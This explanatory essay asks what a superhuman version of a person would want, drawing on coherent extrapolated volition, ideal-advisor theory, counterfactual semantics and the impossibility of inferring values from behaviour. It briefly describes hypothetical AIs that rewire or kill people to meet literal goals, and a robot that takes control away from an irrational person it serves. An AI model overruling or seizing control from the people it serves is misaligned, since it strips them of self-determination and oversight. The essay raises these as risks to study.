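# What would a person want if they were superhuman and still themselves?

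## What does it mean to ask what a person would want if they were superhuman?

Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would have a very capable AI do what a human would want if that human were as capable as the AI. Several moral philosophers had earlier defined a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Both ideas depend on a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if things were different. Nobody has met a superhuman version of anyone, so it is not obvious that the question of what such a person would want has an answer.

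*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early paper on what goal to give a superintelligent AI, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person helping him knows it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose with the relevant errors and ignorance removed, is to take box B.

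Yudkowsky offers several ways to describe what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because he guessed wrong. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. These descriptions all count against giving him box A, but in other cases they can conflict. A helper who could rewire Fred's brain could make him delighted with an empty box. Fred would not be disappointed, but he still would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Alignment theorists have mostly built on the last, counterfactual description.

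In Yudkowsky's harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from imaginary islands where nobody has heard of computers, and the question for his volition is what code a safe superintelligent AI should have. Fred would need more than one missing fact to answer it. He would have to learn whole disciplines, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Even with a crash course this would take years, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible future Freds would write different AIs. He also wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these future Freds. Still, some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips.

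Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them. At a short distance, the person agrees as soon as someone tells them what their volition is. At a medium distance, they need long education and argument before it seems obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they find it incomprehensible.

H is the actual human, and H+ is the imagined superhuman version. An extrapolation procedure is a rule that takes facts about H and returns what H+ would want. In the box example, the rule is simply to correct one belief and see which box Fred picks. It is much less clear what the rule should be for H+. In Yudkowsky's sketch, the AI takes a model of Fred's brain, adds what it knows about the world, and does "something complicated" that yields a volition.

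### Why not just tell the AI what to do?

The obvious alternative, giving the AI a goal in plain terms, could go badly wrong. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates this with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable and entirely literal being that will forever enforce whatever moral principles a person gives it. The paper then considers machines with the same two traits that follow familiar moral theories. A machine set to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that loop one pleasant experience. One set to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One set to satisfy human desires could find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

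Muehlhauser and Helm use these to prompt intuitions and admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do. The literalness is probably the weaker part of their argument, since a sufficiently capable AI may understand perfectly well what its instructor meant. But understanding an instruction does not correct a mistake in what the instructor meant. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, asks the reader to imagine the Ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence. They would have asked for personal virtues, including perhaps a glorious death in battle. An AI that understood the request perfectly would have done something that later generations regret.

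People also report their own wants unreliably. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they had secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed. Those who missed the swap explained a preference they had never expressed, and some praised a smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn. This is good evidence against taking H's explanations at face value, but it is less clear whether it helps the case for extrapolation. Perhaps the men had firm preferences but poor access to them, in which case a better-informed version of each man could report them correctly. Or perhaps they didn't have much of a preference to report.

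A very capable AI will also have options that H could never have thought of, with consequences H cannot follow. H has no stated preference about most of these options, and better self-knowledge would not solve this problem.

So the designer specifies a way of finding the goal rather than the goal itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies it to humanity as a whole, but other versions apply it to one person. Arbital's article says that what is right, for a given person at a given moment, is the result of running an extrapolation process on that person. It lists three directions for extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

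Oleg Trott (2024), in *Alignment*, proposes a one-sentence instruction telling an AI to do what some chosen person X, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". Trott specifies that X is the person as they were before any artificial superintelligence existed, and argues that the smarter the AI becomes, the better it will understand the sentence. The proposal looks more modest than asking about H+, because X stays human and only the AI is superhuman, but it is hard to keep it that modest when the AI must choose between two plans that no human could understand in a lifetime. X would have no view about those plans, even after thinking for a while. The AI can either stick to choices that X could understand or imagine an X who can understand more, and that second X would be closer to H+.

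One reader told Trott that he had reinvented CEV for a single person. Another listed many doubts, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo's remark that "there is no canonical way to scale" a human up.

### The ideal advisor

Philosophers call the older form of the idea an ideal-advisor theory. On this theory, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for them. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives an influential statement. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his own body, mind, history and circumstances and the laws that govern them. This enhanced version of A, called A+, is asked what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's actual condition. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest of A's identified in this way. In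 Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The wording "what A+ wants for A" is deliberate, because A+ and A may need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but A may need it badly. Similarly, H+ might want things for itself that only a superhuman could use or enjoy. An AI acting for H therefore needs to know what H+ would want for H.

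Railton also holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, which the wants of Lonnie-Plus reflect but do not create. Philosophers still dispute the account. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that it can hardly achieve all its goals.

A+ is already superhuman as defined, but Lonnie needs only one piece of medical knowledge, much as Fred with his boxes needs only one fact about a diamond. The examples that make the idea attractive involve very small changes to a person, and it takes a separate argument to show that the idea still works when the changes are large.

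### Four ways to be superhuman

"If H were superhuman" can describe at least four quite different changes, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for another.

1. H with more facts. H's mind works as it does now, but H has no false beliefs and no relevant gaps in knowledge. Lonnie and the Fred of the two boxes belong here.
2. H after a very long time thinking. H gets no new abilities, only time, perhaps thousands of years of it. Yudkowsky has a miniature version, in which a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought they would see, and prefer, a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
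3. H with new mental faculties. H can do things that no human mind can do at any speed, such as holding every transaction in an economy in view at once.
4. An AI built from a model of H and then made superhuman. Engineers start from a record of H, such as a brain scan or a very large body of H's words and choices, and improve the resulting system until it far exceeds any human.

Authors often combine some of these. Railton gives A+ more facts and greater faculties in one step. Yudkowsky uses "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter and having more neurons as well, and says the choice is arbitrary. The difference matters because extra time doesn't change the design of H's mind, while a new faculty does, and somebody has to decide which faculty to add. Changes further down the list tend to produce someone less like H, but not always. Ten thousand years of solitary thought might change H more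 than a modest improvement in memory would.

### When does such a question have an answer?

A useful standard for this comes from the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who proposed in the early twentieth century that a problem is well-posed if it has a solution, it has only one, and the solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Given the temperatures along a metal rod now, the equation for heat flow gives one forecast for an hour ahead, and small measurement errors cause only small errors in the forecast. Running the equation backwards to find the temperatures an hour ago fails the third condition. A ripple in the data with spatial frequency k grows by a factor of e^(αk²t), where t is the time and α measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. That factor is enormous for fine ripples, so an error too small for any thermometer to detect can swamp the result.

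Some questions about a superhuman H easily pass the test for being well-posed. Arbital's article supposes that H's brain could represent everything a superintelligence knew, and asks how many grains of sand H would then think there were on a beach. This has one answer, whatever H's mood, because the answer depends on how many grains are there. It is much less clear what determines the answer when the question is what H would want. The article proposes that H's present way of deciding, mistakes included, already approximates some very complicated logical function, and that this function determines the answer. That is a substantial claim, which we can test against the conditions for a well-posed question.

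Existence fails if "H, but superhuman" does not pick out a definite situation. Railton saw that A+ might have this problem and offered two tentative replies. First, people do seem to have definite answers about how someone's desires would shift after a small change of belief. A large change is a series of small ones, so the series might lead all the way to A+ if the order of the changes doesn't matter. Second, people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so if the description of A+ fixes all his beliefs, it may largely fix his desires too. Railton attaches a "big 'if'" to each reply. Both replies rely on beliefs, so even if they succeed, they mainly support the case of H with more facts and give little support to the cases of new faculties or an AI built from a model.

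Uniqueness allows for ties. Railton accepts that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A, and he regards this as harmless. An AI could then pursue any of them. The serious failure would be if equally reasonable procedures produced two versions of H+ that wanted incompatible things and each rejected what the other wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm favour extrapolation, but one of the unsolved problems they list is how to get from the brain's complicated mix of valuation processes to a unique set of final values.

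The demand for stability applies both to the facts about H and to how the question is worded. Suppose H slept badly the night before the AI modelled him. If a tired H leads to an H+ who wants a world of monasteries, and a rested H leads to an H+ who wants a world of great cities, then the answer depends on H's sleep and the AI should not rely on it. But some small differences matter. A litre of water in Lonnie's body may decide whether milk is good for him, and a sound procedure ought to respond to that. So the stability condition has to specify which differences count, and presumably H should have a say in that.

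This question needs two conditions beyond those a mathematician would require, because a procedure could return a single, stable answer that has nothing to do with H.

The superhuman version of a person (H+) must still be that person (H). Yudkowsky illustrates this with a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his volition from the waving of the leaves. This procedure does not extrapolate Fred's volition, even if we call it that and the leaves wave the same way every time.

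H must also have reason to heed the answer. Arbital's article notes that the things that can change a person's mind might include rotating spiral patterns that in effect hack the brain. Someone who stared at such a pattern might well remain the same person, with the same memories and most of the same character, and might want something new with complete and lasting conviction. H would have no reason to want it too. The two demands are separate, since a person can also have good reason to heed someone else, as Lonnie does when a doctor tells him to put down the milk.

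## Does "if this person were a superhuman AI" describe a definite situation?

We can ask whether a superhuman H is still H only if the phrase "if H were a superhuman AI" describes some situation. Philosophers usually explain such phrases with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular account in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It says that "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A is so.

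We think a glass that stayed on its shelf would have broken if it had dropped. There are also possible worlds where the glass drops and a wizard's spell makes it indestructible, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). We ignore those worlds because they add a wizard as well as a fall, which makes them less like ours than worlds where the glass just drops.

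Similarity is meant to solve a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. When we suppose that someone struck a match that was never struck, we have to decide which other facts to keep. We keep the oxygen in the room and the dryness of the match, but we can't keep every other fact, because one of them is that the match stayed unlit. Goodman considered keeping only the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, but he saw that this explains one counterfactual with another.

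Adding detail to the "if" clause can also reverse the answer. An amateur runner would have won the race if she were an Olympic athlete, lost if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, and won if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg racing snails. This is a problem for Railton, who hopes to reach his idealised A+ through a series of small changes. We can't infer what H would want after learning a great deal from what he would want after learning a little of it, because possible worlds with more changes are less like the actual world, and H's wants may be different in them.

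### What stays fixed?

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave two sentences that show how much the answer depends on the speaker. In one, Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War. In the other, he would have used catapults. Someone who wants to bring out Caesar's ruthlessness will keep his character, update his weapons and prefer the bomb, while someone who is talking about the weapons he knew will prefer the catapults. They need not disagree about any fact concerning Caesar or Korea. Quine thought that a listener could only guess what to hold fixed from "a sympathetic sense of the fabulist's purpose". *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger, 2017) quotes this passage and largely defends it.

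The same choice comes up with H. Suppose H is a cautious man who checks the gas twice. If we hold his temperament fixed and add an AI's abilities, H+ will be cautious too, and might want a slow future with many safeguards for H. But perhaps H is cautious because he has only one body, and an AI with a thousand backup copies has much less to fear. If we put H in the AI's situation and let his caution adjust to it, H+ may be willing to gamble. The purpose of the exercise rules out the equivalent of the catapults, since there is no point in consulting a superhuman who knows only what H knows. But it doesn't determine whether we should consult the cautious H+ or the one willing to gamble.

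Lewis did not think there was a single correct measure of similarity that could decide this. Rieger reports that he compared the question to whether Seattle is more like San Francisco or Los Angeles, which depends on how much one cares about things like climate and architecture.

In 1979 Lewis proposed some default rules for ranking worlds by how close they are to the actual one. The most important is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature. The second is to match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations of law. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. Lewis worked backwards to these rules from cases such as "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", and they seem to give a strange result for H. The closest worlds would share our history for as long as they can while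 still making H superhuman without a large violation of law. H+ would then be the product of whichever route branches off latest. If that route ran through a company that wanted a tireless salesman, H+ might want to sell things. A rough resemblance between H+'s character and H's would count for almost nothing in the ranking. Nobody who proposes to follow H+ has this in mind. Lewis allowed that other contexts call for other rankings, but someone would then have to specify which ranking to use for H.

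Sometimes several worlds tie for closest. Quine's example was the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, a world where both were French seems as close as one where both were Italian. On Lewis's account, "both would have been French" and "both would have been Italian" are both false. Stalnaker, whose account uses a single closest world, considers both claims indeterminate. Similarly, if H+ wants a world of monasteries in some of the closest worlds and a world of great cities in others, neither account gives the AI an answer to act on.

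Rieger opens with an old joke about a boy whose father tells him to talk only about food, family and philosophy on a date. The girl doesn't like potato pancakes and doesn't have a sister, so the boy asks, "If you had a sister, would she like potato pancakes?" The girl could have had a sister, but hardly anything about the actual world settles what that sister would like. We are better off with H+ because we have H to start from, but H may settle only some of what H+ would want.

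Lewis was fairly optimistic about this vagueness because he thought many counterfactuals are true on every reasonable way of weighing the similarities, and we can rely on those. Yudkowsky's point that Fred would not want a solar system full of paperclips is probably one of them. Rieger replies that agreement about a counterfactual might reflect only shared prejudice, with no obvious way to test it. His main conclusion is that counterfactuals are unfit for describing a reality independent of human minds. That matters less here, since the aim is to serve H, and H's own interests may be a good guide to which similarities matter. But the cautious H+ and the gambler are both reasonable readings, so Lewis's optimism doesn't extend to the cases where an AI would most need advice about risk.

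### "If I were you"

People often give advice by imagining themselves in someone else's place, as in "If I were you, I'd take the job." Philosophers call this sort of sentence a counteridentical, because its "if" clause treats two different people as the same person. Goodman noticed that swapping the names can change what follows. If I were Julius Caesar, I would not be alive in the twentieth century, but if Julius Caesar were me, he would be. This is odd because both "if" clauses state the same identity, so the order of the names should make no difference.

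*Counteridenticals* (Kocurek 2018) collects more evidence of this kind. If Alice is running for mayor and tells Beth, "If I were you, I would vote for me", she is asking for Beth's vote. If she says "I would vote for myself" instead, she is advising Beth to vote for Beth. Kocurek also shows that "if I were you" is not always short for "if I were in your position". "If I were you, I would not be in your position" makes sense, but "If I were in your position, I would not be in your position" does not.

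His own account develops a remark by Lewis that the person we imagine should be in "your predicament with my ideas". Lewis held that each thing exists in only one possible world. What makes it true that Alice could have been tall is that another world contains a tall counterpart of Alice, someone who resembles her at least as closely as anyone else there does. Which resemblances count depends on the context, and a single sentence can use several kinds. Kocurek marks them with numbers, so that "If I were you, I would bet on that horse" becomes

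(I₁ = you₂) > Bet(I₁, that horse₃)

where ">" stands for the counterfactual. In a typical conversation, 1 stands for resemblance in beliefs, 2 for resemblance in predicament and 3 for bodily resemblance between horses. The sentence is true if, in all the closest worlds where somebody has my beliefs and your predicament, that person bets on the horse.

"If H were a superhuman AI" is not strictly a counteridentical, because it puts H in a category and doesn't identify him with a particular individual. But Deigan (2017), in *Counterfactual Double Lives*, finds the same behaviour in "If I were a police officer, I would arrest me", which supposes only a change of job. So we can borrow Kocurek's notation:

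(H₁ is a superhuman AI) > (H₁ wants X for H₃)

Here 3 refers to someone in H's actual human predicament. The difference between H₁ and H₃ resembles the difference between Alice's "myself" and "me", and Railton relied on it when he asked what A+ would want for A.

The number 1 is harder to interpret. If it stands for resemblance in values, the sentence is about an AI that cares about what H cares about. If it stands for resemblance in life history, the sentence is about an AI that grew out of H's life, whatever it cares about now. Kocurek suggests settling the interpretation by adding a phrase to each name, as in "If I, with my beliefs, were you, as a bettor". For H we would have to complete "If H, with his ...", and "values" isn't enough, because H's caution might be one of his values or a sensible response to having one body. Kocurek's account shows where in the sentence this choice has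 to go, but the speaker still has to make it.

### Could H have been an AI at all?

A more drastic objection is that the question supposes something impossible. The argument runs as follows.

1. H is essentially human, which means that he could not have existed without being human.
2. No superhuman AI is human.
3. So there is no possible world in which H is a superhuman AI.
4. On the standard account, if there is no possible world in which A is so, every sentence of the form "if A were so, C would be so" is true.
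5. So it is true that if H were a superhuman AI he would want X, and it is also true that he would want not-X.

An AI that looked for true sentences about what H would want could then find one to support any goal. This argument applies to an AI built from a model of H, and perhaps to H with enough new mental faculties. It doesn't apply to H with more facts or a very long time to think, since he would still be human.

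The claim that H is essentially human resembles a common view that whales are mammals by nature and so could not have been fish. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives a serious argument for the fourth step, which may look like a trick. Write [A] for the set of possible worlds where A is true. Whether C would be true if A were true should depend only on [A] and on [A] ∩ [C], the set of A-worlds where C is also true. When A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever C is, so all counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses must have the same truth value. "If A were true, A would be true" should always be true, so all of these counterfactuals are true.

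Similarly, logicians count both "every unicorn is gentle" and "every unicorn is a fish" as true, because there are no unicorns to be counterexamples.

The result still sounds wrong to many people. *Counterparts and Counterpossibles; Impossibility without Impossible Worlds* gives the example of water with a different molecular structure, which philosophers generally consider impossible. On the standard view, it is true that ice would still form if water had a different structure, and also true that it would not. Williamson points out that sentences like these can be informative even though they are all true. Someone who trusts the speaker and hears "If Plato had been identical with Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5" can work out that Plato could not have been Socrates. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it doesn't help an AI that needs a reason to prefer one goal to another.

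The most direct reply is to deny that H is essentially human. Someone who thinks that H is fundamentally a thinking being, or a certain chain of memories and intentions, has no reason to accept that claim. Which view is right depends on the theory of personal identity. One could also question the claim that no superhuman AI is human, since an AI that began as a faithful copy of a human mind would be human in some respects.

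Counterpart theory offers another reply to the impossibility argument. In *Counterparts of Persons and Their Bodies*, Lewis wanted to say both that a person is identical with his body and that he might have switched bodies. These claims seem to contradict each other, because the body could not have switched away from itself. Lewis answered that "I" and "my body" can name the same thing but pick out different counterparts of it. Similarly, the claim that H could not have been an AI is true when we think of him as an organism and false when we think of him in terms of his memories and values. Anyone extrapolating H's values thinks of him in the second way, so on this view the argument does not apply to them.

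I think this is the best of the replies, but it has costs.

 

On Kocurek's reading of Lewis, a counterpart of H only needs to resemble him at least as closely as anything else in its world does. In a world without humans, his counterpart might be something he would find thoroughly foreign. H can also have several counterparts in one world. Suppose engineers build two AIs from the same scan of H, and one wants monasteries while the other wants cities. Kocurek would count this as two possibilities within one world, since H might have been either AI, much as Lewis said that he might have been either of a pair of twins. A counterfactual has to hold in all the closest possibilities, so if these two are equally close, there is no definite answer to whether H would want monasteries or cities. Kocurek's account also makes some facts about identity contingent, which philosophers who follow Saul Kripke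 reject.

Other philosophers keep the impossible "if" clause and add impossible worlds to the theory. Williamson discusses an example based on Daniel Nolan's work. Suppose the philosopher Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. It seems true that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. If there are impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds, and we can rank them by similarity to ours, then the children don't care in the closest ones, so the first claim is true and the second is false.

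Williamson objects that appealing to impossible worlds makes counterfactuals behave in two very different ways. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus. Defenders of impossible worlds typically have to give up such substitutions when the "if" clause is impossible, and Williamson finds it implausible that the rules of ordinary language would change for these rare cases. He attributes our contrary intuitions to the rule of thumb that "if A, then C" and "if A, then not C" are incompatible, which is reliable only when A is possible. Kocurek worries instead that impossible worlds are so flexible that a theorist can use them to fit almost any observation.

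This dispute matters less for H than one might expect. Even if we allow impossible worlds, we still have to decide which of the worlds where H is an AI are closest, and that again means choosing between the cautious H+ and the gambler. We face the same choice if we deny that H is essentially human.

### Replacing the question with a procedure

A designer can avoid these problems by giving up the counterfactual and writing an extrapolation procedure, f, instead. The designer gives f data about the actual H, such as a brain scan, and tells the AI to act on the output, f(H). It no longer matters whether H could have been an AI, because f(H) is calculated from facts about H as he is. Yudkowsky does this in Fred's case.

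f(H) exists if the calculation finishes, and it has only one value if the calculation involves no randomness. That value is then as definite as the ten-thousandth digit of pi, which is fixed whether or not anyone works it out.

A definite answer can still be useless. If f returns "fill the solar system with paperclips" for every person, it meets all of Hadamard's conditions, but its answer doesn't depend on what H wants.

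Yudkowsky's potted plant example suggests that a designer can't check f by its own results. Yudkowsky thinks Fred would object to having his volition read from the leaves, and adds that his prediction doesn't just come from imagining the leaves waving westward. If the leaves did reveal Fred's volition, we would have to consult them about his objections too, and they might wave in favour of the procedure. So the objection has to come from the actual Fred, or from some standard other than f.

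One such standard is the original counterfactual, under which f is correct if it returns what H would want if he were superhuman. But then the designer needs to know what to hold fixed, which is the problem f was meant to avoid. Another standard is H's own approval. Yudkowsky's procedure would ask whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before asking what that volition recommends. Someone could likewise ask H today whether he considers his caution part of who he is, a question he can understand even though he may not know the answer.

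H's approval means more if he can find out what he is approving. A designer who writes f by hand has to decide what happens to H's caution, and H can read that decision and object to it. But Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless to write such a procedure as an ordinary program, and expects that people would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate. The decision about H's caution may then be in what the AI has learned, where H would find it much harder to see.

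## Can a person's abilities be raised while their values stay fixed?

A designer or trained AI that decides what happens to H's caution has to separate H's abilities, such as memory, foresight and self-control, which go up, from H's values, which stay as they are. Every version of H+ so far has assumed that the two can be separated.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that studying H's behaviour is not enough by itself to find the dividing line, even for an AI that can predict that behaviour perfectly.

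### Planners and rewards

They describe a person with three functions. A policy, π, gives what H would do in every situation he could meet. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much H values it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of H's skill at reasoning along with his biases and lapses. H's behaviour is what comes out when his planner works on his reward:

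p(R) = π

Any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a possible reading of H. To make H superhuman with the same values, an AI would keep R and replace p with a perfect planner. So the AI needs to know R, but it can learn only π from H's behaviour.

Suppose H smokes a cigarette that gives him 10 units of pleasure now and does 40 units of damage to his later health. He might be a contented smoker, who cares about his later health only a fifth as much as he cares about pleasure today. Then the cigarette is worth 10 − 40/5 = 2 to him, and he makes no mistake in smoking it. Or he might be an impulsive smoker, who cares about his later health as much as pleasure today. Then the cigarette is worth 10 − 40 = −30 to him, but he smokes it because, when he has the packet in his hand, his planner counts only a fifth of the damage and the cigarette looks like a gain of 2.

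More observation won't show which reading is correct. On either reading, H will refuse a stronger cigarette that does 60 units of damage, because 10 − 60/5 = −2, and will smoke one that does only 20. The two smokers make the same choice for every combination of pleasure and damage because the same factor of one fifth appears in both calculations, as part of R for the contented smoker and part of p for the impulsive one.

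The two readings lead to different wishes when H becomes superhuman. The contented smoker has no fault for the upgrade to remove, so his H+ still values the cigarette at 2 and would want an AI to keep H supplied. The upgrade does remove the impulsive smoker's fault, so his H+ values the cigarette at −30 and would want the AI to keep cigarettes away from H.

The AI could try to hedge. If H is impulsive, giving him the cigarette leaves him worse off by 30, and if he is contented, withholding it leaves him worse off by only 2. So the AI should withhold the cigarette whenever it thinks the probability that H is impulsive is above 1 in 16. But it can't get that probability from H's behaviour, which both readings predict equally well. It also has to assume that the 30 and the 2 are on the same scale. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which action is best, so the AI can't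 infer the scale from behaviour either.

### Why the simplest reading may be wrong

The smoker's behaviour has two plausible readings, but many implausible ones fit it too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since p can be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. So H's behaviour is compatible with his wanting a solar system full of paperclips, if he is bad enough at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function H might have on which the AI does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

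When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They give three "degenerate" pairs that are very simple by this measure. The table's last column adds what H+ would want if H's planner became perfect and his reward stayed the same.

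| Pair | What H values | How H decides | What H+ would want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every action scores 0 | He follows π whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
| (p_g, R_π) | Doing what π prescribes, which scores 1 while everything else scores 0 | He takes the action with the highest immediate score | To carry on exactly as H does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Not doing what π prescribes, which scores −1 while everything else scores 0 | He takes the action with the lowest immediate score | To do anything except what H does |

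The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as a compatible pair can be. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce π by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it can't be much more complicated than π. This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name, but only if they already knew the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a measure that penalises slow programs as well as long ones, and find that the problem remains.

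A fourth wrong reading is more worrying because it looks less artificial. Suppose (p, R) is the correct reading of H, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. The reversed pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the correct one, but its H+ wants for H whatever H most wants to avoid.

The argument that Occam's razor leads an AI astray requires the degenerate pairs to be simple and the correct pair to be a good deal more complicated. The second claim is weaker, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. They point out that a correct planner would have to include every human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of H would include how strongly such numbers affect him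 and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

But that detail shows up in H's behaviour, so π must be complicated too. The shortest program that produces π might work by way of H's actual wants and reasoning, since those produced his behaviour. In that case Occam's razor would favour the correct pair, though only by a small margin. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability. If the reversed pair were three bits longer than the correct one, and these were the only two candidates, the AI would still give the reversed pair one chance in nine, which is too high a risk of a superintelligence pursuing the opposite of what H wants.

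### Looking for values in other places

An AI might examine H's brain as well as relying on behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can only beat her if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact negatives of each other.

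If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. But this only works if we know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels.

A scan of the smoker's brain might find one circuit that registers the full 40 units of damage and another that shrinks the figure before he acts, which would be evidence that he is impulsive. Someone could still describe the shrinking as his view of how much the distant future matters, so even a complete wiring diagram would need some interpretation.

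The AI could also listen to H. Suppose the smoker often says he wishes he could stop, and has secretly paid for three courses of treatment. Most people would conclude that he is impulsive, and they would probably be right. In the formal framework, though, speaking and paying are actions, so they are already part of π, and a strange enough planner could produce them in a smoker who is content to smoke. People reject the strange planner because they assume a man who secretly pays for help wants it.

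Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely. They note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. If behaviour and simplicity can't explain that agreement, people must share further assumptions. A designer could try to give an AI the same ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few would be enough.

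This reply rules out the worst cases, the reversed and degenerate pairs, because nobody understands a friend by supposing that he tries to fail at everything he does. It helps less when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's reports of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. So if an AI asks H whether his caution is a value or a stopgap, his answer might depend on the previous question.

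H may still have real values that his behaviour doesn't reveal, since the theorem only concerns what an observer can work out from behaviour. But he may not. If his brain doesn't store values separately from the parts that act on them, "contented" and "impulsive" may be two descriptions of the same man. An AI told to keep his values and raise his abilities would then have to choose what to count as his values, because he would have no separate set of values for it to copy.

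That choice also affects how the AI treats H today. The more of his behaviour it attributes to flaws in his planner, the more it can gain by overruling him. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best serves an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They add that their framework does not yet capture ideas like self-determination. H may care a great deal about self-determination, and an AI using this framework could mistake that for a bias.

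### What happens when H's concepts are wrong?

Even an AI with the right reward function would have to work out what the function refers to. H's values concern things he believes in, such as his friends, his health and perhaps his soul. H+ would have a much better picture of the world, and some of these things might not be in it.

This is an example of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. If the agent defines its goal in terms of one model and then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. Then it learns quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly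 defined objects. The agent now knows more, but it can no longer tell which states of the world it prefers.

An agent has experiences whatever the true physics turns out to be, so defining its goal in terms of them might avoid the crisis. De Blanc is dissatisfied with this for artificial agents, because their builders care about the world itself and an agent may be able to manipulate its own inputs. The approach seems no better for H. If he wants his daughter to be safe, a convincing video of her being safe wouldn't give him what he wants.

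De Blanc's own approach is to look for a map, φ, that translates each state in the new model into a state, or a mixture of states, in the old one. The agent's original utility function, U, assigns each old state a number for how good it is, so the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)). To choose φ, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible.

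De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program matches the new right end to the old one, so the agent still goes there, as most people would expect. The program splits the middle of the new corridor about evenly between the two inner places of the old one.

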